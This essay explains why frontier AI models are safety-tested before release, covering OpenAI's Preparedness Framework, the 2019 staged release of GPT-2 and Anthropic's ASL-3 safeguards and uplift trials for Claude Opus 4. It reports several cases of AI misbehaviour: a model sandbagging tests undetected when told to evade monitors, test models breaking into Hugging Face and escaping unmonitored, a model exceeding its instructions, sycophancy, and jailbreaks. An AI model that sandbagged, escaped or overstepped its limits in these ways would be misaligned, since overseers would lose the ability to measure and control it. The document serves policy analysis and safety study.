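# Why AI systems are tested for safety before release: misuse, unintended consequences and the amplification of harmful content

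## What a safety precondition is, and the three kinds of harm it answers

A safety precondition is a rule that an AI model may not go into use until its developer has run specified tests or put specified safeguards in place. AI companies began publishing such rules for themselves in September 2023, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have since built on them. The rules apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That level keeps rising, so the best model of 2023 would not count as a frontier model today. The UK government adopted much the same definition in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023).

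Deployment means putting a model to use, and it usually happens in steps. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model, for instance to write code. In limited deployment, selected partners also get access. General release opens the model to the public. Some developers use a staged release, in which they publish small versions before large ones, or admit one group of users after another, and study the effects in between. OpenAI tried this with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019.

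How the public gets the model also matters. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") and run the model on their own hardware.

AI companies tend to give their strongest systems to their own staff first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have become more open about public releases, but that far less is known about how they decide on internal use.

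### Tested, disclosed, or shown safe enough

The weakest precondition requires the developer only to test the model, so the developer can meet it whatever the results are. One example is the requirement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that every covered model go through a set of automated tests before deployment.

A stronger rule requires the developer to publish what it found, usually in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. A developer can disclose these risks frankly and still release the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the same day it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

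The strongest rule requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the developer may argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

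The safety case is the strongest kind of precondition, but it relies on the least settled science, and nobody yet makes one for AI to the standard of a nuclear plant. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes the full safety case as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. Ziosi and colleagues argue that engineers developed safety cases for mature technology, and that no safety case can rule out a danger nobody has thought to list, so a polished one may create false confidence.

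### Misuse, unintended consequences and amplification

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose using a model. For example, a scammer misuses a chatbot by having it write letters that pretend to be from a pensioner's bank.

An unintended consequence is harm from a model's behaviour that neither its developer nor its user wanted. For example, an AI office assistant asked to free up disk space might delete the only copy of the accounts. Some of these harms are mistakes. Others come from misalignment, where a model pursues ends or takes actions its developers and users did not want. A mild and common form is sycophancy, where the model flatters and agrees with users at the expense of truth or of their interests.

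Amplification makes harmful content more frequent, more convincing or more widely seen, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a chatbot might pick up a false rumour about a vaccine and repeat it in thousands of conversations, in better prose than the original.

Misuse differs from unintended consequences in intent. Amplification concerns how widely harm spreads, so it can accompany either. A swindler who uses an AI system to send fifty thousand letters is both misusing it and amplifying harm. The developer of a sycophantic model that endorses the delusions of every user who brings it one also amplifies harm, but unintentionally.

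One ability can also contribute to both misuse and misalignment. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI plans separately for criminals using the model's hacking skill and for the model using it without permission. The two risks call for different safeguards, which are measures that lower risk, such as trained refusal, filtering, monitoring or restricted access. Vetting customers keeps out criminals, but it doesn't stop a model from breaking into a system nobody asked it to access.

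Amplification fits poorly into company rules. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, saying that persuasion risks do not amount to severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed to the old top threshold, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief contrary to their own interest. Of the twelve company policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares, only those of Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation or persuasion among their threats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote in May 2026 to match its practices to legal requirements, has a risk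 tier for harmful manipulation.

### Why act before release

Most industries learned how to be safe from their accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that frontier AI can safely do the same, since some of the possible harms are irreversible or global and abilities may arrive before the safeguards do. This worry rests on four separate reasons for acting early, each of which fails under certain conditions.

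One reason to test before release is scale. A careless doctor harms only their own patients, but a flaw in a model reaches millions of users on the same day, so the first accidents may be numerous and serious. This reason is weaker when the developer limits who gets the model, and it doesn't apply to faults that appear only in real use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. More testing in advance might not have revealed these failures, but a small first deployment did.

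A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded the weights, and anyone with modest skill can retrain it to remove its refusals. The check before release is the last one the developer controls. Under OpenAI's framework, a release of weights therefore counts as a new deployment, and OpenAI's testers are supposed to retrain the model as an attacker would.

A hosted model is different because its developer can roll it back within hours. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues from this that hosted models pose relatively low stakes in biology and hacking, since small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before any large-scale misuse. The argument is good but limited, because it depends on someone noticing, and withdrawing the model can't take back a working exploit or laboratory protocol it has already given a user.

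Outsiders bear much of the harm. If a criminal uses a model to lock a hospital's records, the patients suffer though they had no part in the sale, while the developer loses little. Economists call such costs to third parties externalities, and the UK government used the word for the risks that AI companies' thresholds address. Competition adds to the problem because a company that delays a release may lose customers to one that does not. Where the harm falls on paying users, though, they can leave, and bad press provides some of the pressure that a regulator would. The UK government also counted AI's benefits to society, and delaying a release can harm outsiders too, such as a patient who waits longer for a cure.

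Finally, only the developer can see the risk before release, because nobody else has the model, let alone a version without trained refusals. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies in which testers who saw only a model's outputs found fewer of its risks than testers with deeper access. So the duty to look for risks has to fall on the developer, or on people it gives access to.

Sometimes the developer does not see the risk either. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had no monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Governments know more than any AI company about nuclear weapons development, which nobody can study fully outside classified work.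 This is partly why OpenAI's framework tracks nuclear risks less closely than biological ones.

All four reasons would apply to an open-weight model that could help a novice make a pathogen, but hardly any apply to a hosted model that writes slightly better marketing copy. Companies tie their rules to what a model can do because a uniform precondition would be too weak for the first model or absurdly strict for the second.

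Testing some models just before release is too late. The UK government warned in 2023 that a model can cause harm before release if it is leaked, stolen or used internally, and in 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had exceeded its instructions.

### How a company safety framework works

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards. OpenAI's framework is a useful example because the company had to apply its highest threshold to a model in 2026.

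It begins with a list of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria: there is a plausible path to harm, the capability can be measured, the harm would be severe on the scale given above, the harm would be "net new" (out of reach with the tools of about 2021), and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three fields met these criteria in 2025, and each has two thresholds.

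| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, beyond 2021 tools, in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with equipment attached, completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits unaided, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
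| AI self-improvement | Equals a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Does the work of a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for months on end |

A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, it must halt further development.

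The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts safety tests by method and aim. Benchmarks are standard question sets, mostly automated, whose scores testers can compare across models. In red-teaming, people or programs attack or provoke a system to find its failures. Controlled trials compare a group of people who are given the model with a group who are not.

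A maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do before safeguards are added. A safeguard evaluation measures how much still gets through after they are added. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. If 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 35 of 100 complete it with the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

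OpenAI tests a model's capabilities using a version that rarely refuses requests and has the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often check a model's behaviour over short exchanges, which can miss some of the gravest harms because they build up over months of conversation.

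Uplift is one measure of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. Hardly anyone disputes the idea, since withholding a model protects nobody if a library book gives the same instructions, but people disagree about the baseline. OpenAI's biological threshold uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. But another clause lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change publicly, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the rival.

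Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure themselves against competitors can weaken their standards together over time. After one reckless release, each equally dangerous model that follows adds little further risk, but by then the world is much less safe than it was at the start.

In the final stage, staff write up the test results in a capabilities report and the planned protections in a safeguards report. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, under the oversight of a board committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded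 its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Astra was the first model to reach the framework's upper limit. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI acted before it had proof, which came over the following weeks. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit-writing, but its training data might have contained the answers, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

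The pause was partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models meant for deployment. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller work continued. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, so it never had to apply its rule about halting development to a model with the formal rating.

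Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. This is a large improvement on the previous model's 59%, but it still leaves about one attempt in twelve for the filters and monitors behind the model to catch. The framework gives no figure for how many attempts may get past all the safeguards, so it provides no threshold for judging whether they were sufficient. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, which probably improved safety as much as the refusals did.

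The missing number is typical. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may act better or worse than its document, but they do mean that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its word.

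### Cars and medicines

People who favour preconditions often point out that nobody may sell an untested drug or car. The comparison with AI holds only partly. An uplift study uses the same design as a drug trial. In the United States, a carmaker certifies its own compliance with federal safety standards. AI companies do something similar, but they have usually written the standard as well. In aviation, Ziosi and colleagues note, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and the manufacturer has to meet it.

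The comparison with medicines and brakes is limited because AI models differ in what has to be tested. A regulator approves a medicine for a stated illness at a stated dose, but a frontier model has no such list of uses. Models also face many people trying to defeat their safeguards, which brakes do not. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the current models of seven companies. A model can also do more as soon as someone connects it to new tools, while a medicine does not grow stronger in storage. Finally, a model might behave better because it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner on the test bench because engineers had programmed them to, but the worry with AI is that a model might come to do this without anyone intending it.

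The strict rules for drugs, cars and aircraft came about because people died. Setting rules of that quality for AI before accidents happen would mean doing something those industries never managed.

### The case for putting capability first

Opponents hold that gains in capability matter more than caution. They argue that a more capable model brings large and fairly certain benefits in medicine, science and security, where a model like Astra can find flaws for defenders before attackers do. Delay postpones these benefits, and rivals may not wait. Safeguards also have drawbacks after release. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring in research takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors, and it expects Astra's checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security. Opponents can accept all four reasons for acting early and still argue that they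 seldom apply together, because most frontier models are hosted, most faults can be corrected, and one more release usually adds little risk.

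## GPT-2 in 2019: a model released in stages for fear of misuse

Much of this argument goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to release it in full. OpenAI had trained the model only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page. It was a weak model by the standards of 2026. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on widely covered subjects such as Brexit, its output was reasonable only about half the time.

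OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four ways people might misuse the model: to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-produce spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). People were already doing all of this by hand, but OpenAI feared "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", so the case concerns amplification as much as misuse.

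OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. This broke with the norms of the field. Lawfare's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) explains that machine learning researchers expected one another to share advances so that others could check and build on them. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It admitted that other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit who did so first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems.

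In February, OpenAI promised a further public discussion in six months but gave no date for releasing the rest. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second size and began sharing the two larger ones with selected partners. The credibility scores in the table come from the survey described below.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
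|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | no score |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

### What OpenAI and its partners studied between stages

Four research institutions worked with OpenAI to study GPT-2. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's articles, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors could identify its text, and the University of Oregon tested it for bias. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) gives OpenAI's account of the process, first published in August and updated in November.

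The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times story about North Korea and had it write the rest. According to the methodological appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), they recruited readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first round, in July 2019, 125 people read the original story and 125 read each of three GPT-2 versions.

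In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell study had found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples the readers saw, as a propagandist would, so GPT-2 alone would probably have scored lower.

OpenAI published the scores in the table in November. Going from 355 million parameters to 774 million added 0.65 points, and doubling the size again added only 0.19. OpenAI treated this small last gain as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning has a weakness because OpenAI compared the full model with one it had published three months earlier. If a developer compares each stage only with the previous one, every gain can look small while the total keeps growing. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter model released in May.

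Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, found in three experiments that people largely could not tell GPT-2's text from human writing, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and the company supplied early access under a non-disclosure agreement. However, the finding on persuasion weakens OpenAI's warning, so it is hard to attribute to bias in the company's favour.

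Kreps and McCain did not conclude from the survey experiment that GPT-2 posed no danger. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, they noted that Russia's Internet Research Agency, a major source of misinformation in the 2016 US election, had been trying to entrench people's attitudes rather than change them. Easily produced text could also create so much noise that citizens stop listening, an effect that a survey experiment on a few articles can't measure.

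Detection went less well. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell the full model's output from human-written web pages, and it caught about 95% of GPT-2's text. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. On a website that receives a million genuine posts a day, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of them would flag 50,000, while one that wrongly flags 0.1% would flag 1,000. Accuracy also fell when GPT-2 was fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a chosen set of texts.

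The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could use the model, but OpenAI found no sign that they did. By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

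Meanwhile other people were rebuilding the model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size version. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced a replica and planned to release it in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking with the company and others. (In *Addendum*, he admitted that his model was not identical to GPT-2 and that he had made beginner's mistakes in measuring its quality.)

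Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated GPT-2. According to *OpenGPT-2*, neither had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and put the weights online. By late August, more than two months before OpenAI's final release, anyone could download a model of about the same size and quality.

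### Hype, copying and defence

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine learning researchers saw the February announcement as a bid for media attention. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms, even if this model was not especially risky.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model but refused access to researchers. The press then ran headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". OpenAI had published only a bulleted list of dangers, with no estimate of how likely or serious each was. Hugh Zhang, in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), added that OpenAI had hand-picked its examples. Its showpiece, a news story about unicorns, seemed to give the animals one horn in the first sentence and four in the second.

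The complaint about the missing risk assessment was fair. But Jeremy Howard, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), thought researchers who dismissed the model had missed why it mattered. GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an earlier system, yet every layperson Howard spoke to was amazed, and few people had taken warnings about such systems seriously until they saw one work.

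OpenAI also needed publicity if it wanted a public debate. Eric Zelikman said so openly in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype". He thought that flatly refusing to release the model had more emotional force than refusing until better laws were in place. A warning can therefore be sincere and also serve as publicity, and the motive behind it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

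The critics had a stronger argument about copying. Howard estimated that rebuilding the model would cost about $50,000 for a month on 80 rented graphics processors, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, and the Brown students' bill supported his estimate. A government meddling in a foreign election could easily pay that much, but a small research group often could not. The price would also be an obstacle for a spammer, whose business depends on tiny returns from huge numbers of messages. Withholding the full model may therefore have delayed petty misuse by a few months, but it is very unlikely to have stopped a government.

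Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI's findings partly support this, since detectors trained on the output of larger models were more accurate. OpenAI also gave detection as a reason for the November release.

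However, outsiders could do some of this research without the weights, since OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each model size in May. The samples were little help in studying fine-tuned versions, which a serious propagandist would probably use. That required the model itself, which only OpenAI's chosen partners had.

Zhang also made a broader argument for openness. Secrecy makes sense for destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, Zhang wrote, because knowing about a bomb protects nobody from it, but deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as happened with the photo editor Photoshop. Zelikman answered that people rely on written language far more than on pictures, and that GPT-2 could fake public opinion by filling a forum with varied comments on one side of an issue. General scepticism is probably not enough of a defence against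 this kind of fake consensus, because a reader who knows that such comments exist still can't tell which ones they are.

Both sides also argued over an analogy from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". EFF replied that society, unlike software, has no maker who can issue a fix, and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. Howard, who ended undecided, still saw value in a warning period and was reluctant to normalize releasing a threat before anyone could prepare.

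OpenAI's later steps addressed some of these objections. It committed to a staged release, gave outside researchers access and eventually published everything except the original dataset and training code. But OpenAI itself chose which researchers got access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering report.

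Defenders of the decision could agree with much of the critics' argument. Zelikman expected someone to put a copy online within months, but he wanted the field to work out its rules on a case with modest stakes before it faced a dangerous one. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, likewise told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had done little good because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

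### What followed

The precedent of limiting a model's release lasted. Grover's developers also released their model in stages in 2019, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3, the far larger successor to GPT-2, to a limited group of users in a private test. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws.

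OpenAI released GPT-2 in progressively larger versions and eventually published the full model's weights. With GPT-3, it instead kept the weights and gradually gave more users access to a hosted model. Hosting lets a developer watch for misuse and charge for access. In 2019, EFF had feared that large private labs would come to see withholding their work as acceptable. The spread of closed models is consistent with both that fear and the hopes of those who defended staged release. It is unclear how much of the later caution came from GPT-2's example and how much from commercial interest.

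Staged release was also easily disrupted for models whose developers meant to publish the weights. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

No widespread misuse of GPT-2 ever came to light. Critics can point out that the Brown replica had been online since August and the full model since November, and that detectors were still inadequate then. If the delay alone had been preventing serious harm, some of that harm should have appeared once the delay ended. Its apparent absence is decent evidence that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

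The lack of observed misuse of GPT-2 is weaker evidence of its safety than it seems, because nobody could see most of what people did with the model once they had downloaded it. GPT-3 requests passed through OpenAI's own service, where the company caught hundreds of people trying to misuse the model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that many of them were doing things the company had not expected or had thought rare, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it feared long fake articles, but the limit had little effect on violations of its rules. It came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater danger. The Cornell tests of GPT-2 used news stories, so they may have covered the less important case.

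Even a perfect record of no misuse would be only weak evidence against a small risk. Suppose one person in 2019 thought GPT-2 had a 10% chance of causing a wave of misuse, another thought it had no chance, and an onlooker considered each equally likely to be right. The first person would then expect no wave with 90% probability, and the second with 100%. If no wave occurred, the onlooker's confidence in the first person should fall, by Bayes' rule, from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 47%. If the first person had put the chance of a wave at 90%, it should fall to about 9%. OpenAI never gave a number, so nobody can say how much the absence of a wave would count against its warning.

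The outcome doesn't vindicate OpenAI either. Showing that the warning or the delay prevented harm would require knowing what would have happened without them, which can't be observed. A better argument for the delay is that OpenAI could release the model later but couldn't take it back once it was out. That justified some delay under uncertainty, but it doesn't establish how long the delay should have been. The delay also hindered detection research and people who wanted to build on the model.

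By May 2024 a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20, as Simon Willison noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024). Looking back on the decision that year, Clark, by then at Anthropic, wrote that well-founded forecasts of AI harms do come true eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity. Willison quotes the passage in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024).

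Clark had grown wary of using such forecasts to justify strict policies. Another excerpt in *GPT2 five years on* shows that he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers or make large open models harder to release, because he thought governments seldom give back powers they have gained. He still supported one recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should systematically measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

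## Claude Opus 4 in 2025: safeguards against biological misuse before the danger was proved

Critics of the GPT-2 decision complained that OpenAI had given no estimate of how likely or serious the dangers were. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with a stated threshold, measurements and stricter safeguards, but it still could not say whether the model was dangerous enough to need those safeguards.

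Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every earlier Claude model had run under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The baseline was what such people could do with the tools available in 2023. ASL-4 concerned help for state weapons programmes. In Claude Opus 4's system card, Anthropic explained that it concentrated on biology because a pandemic would have the largest consequences.

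The policy requires the higher standard when a model reaches the threshold, and also when Anthropic has not yet shown that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4, but could not rule out the need for ASL-3. It did rule out ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that it tested at the same time. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as proactive, which let the company practise with them before it was sure they were needed.

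### What the stricter standard added

Anthropic's main addition to deployment was a set of classifiers, small AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, tricks that repeatedly defeat the safeguards and so could help someone through a long project. Anthropic did not aim to stop people from looking up single facts that are already easy to find. It also paid outsiders to attack the classifiers, searched past conversations for successful jailbreaks, and planned to train new classifiers on imitations of whatever it found.

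These safeguards don't help if someone steals the weights, because a thief can run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic put more than 100 security controls in place, mainly to stop sophisticated non-state groups. Two people must now approve access to the weights. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a model this large would take longer to steal. To use invented figures, a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days to leave through a connection capped at one megabyte per second, which might give staff time to notice.

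### Anthropic's own trial

Anthropic could not settle the matter with multiple-choice tests because models had become too good at them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows models rapidly approaching perfect scores on most of the public tests in this field. A high score also doesn't show whether the model enables a person to do anything new.

An uplift trial addresses this more directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic gives its control groups internet access because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative to an AI model.

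In the Opus 4 trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The version of Claude they used had its safeguards removed, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
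| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was below that limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to count as a pass. That was reasonable with groups this small. If the true averages lay at opposite ends of their ranges, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

Anthropic held that a ratio of 5, or a gain of 80 percentage points, would mean significant additional risk, but the trial could not have reached this upper threshold. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from the other group would have given a ratio of 4 and a gain of 75 points. The trial could therefore only clear the model or leave its risk uncertain.

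Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treated scores above 80% as a sign of danger and scores below 50% as reassuring. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model over three days and saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, well short of the threshold of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor.

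Anthropic is the only company with a human uplift trial listed in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers. The comparison is by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Carrying out a written plan can also take tacit knowledge, the practical skills that biologists learn in the lab and seldom write down. Anthropic admitted that it did not know how much this barrier matters, and that some experts think its importance may be overstated.

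*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test so far. In the summer of 2025, the researchers put 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included Opus 4, and none had safety classifiers switched on.

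Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included useless ones. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that the models would have helped.

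The smaller results look better for the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the main one had not shown a clear benefit, so it deserves less weight.

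### What a null result can exclude

Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to estimate a ratio precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from models cutting novices' chances by about three quarters to models multiplying them by about two and a half.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

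The trial does make a very large average effect unlikely, such as a fivefold rise in novices' success with the models of mid-2025. That is useful to know, because some of the public had feared roughly this. But averages can mislead here, because an attack needs only one capable and persistent group. The volunteers had only eight weeks, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work. In other ways the tasks were easier than a real attempt, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to join the steps into one project.

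The two trials also conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic gave partial credit for plans, while Hong and colleagues' main measure was all or nothing. Every participant in Anthropic's trial made at least one critical error, so if Deloitte had marked the plans only as workable or not, both groups might have scored zero, giving Anthropic a null result too. When Hong and colleagues counted partial progress, they also found that the models helped. Both sets of results are consistent with a model that helps novices make progress but not finish.

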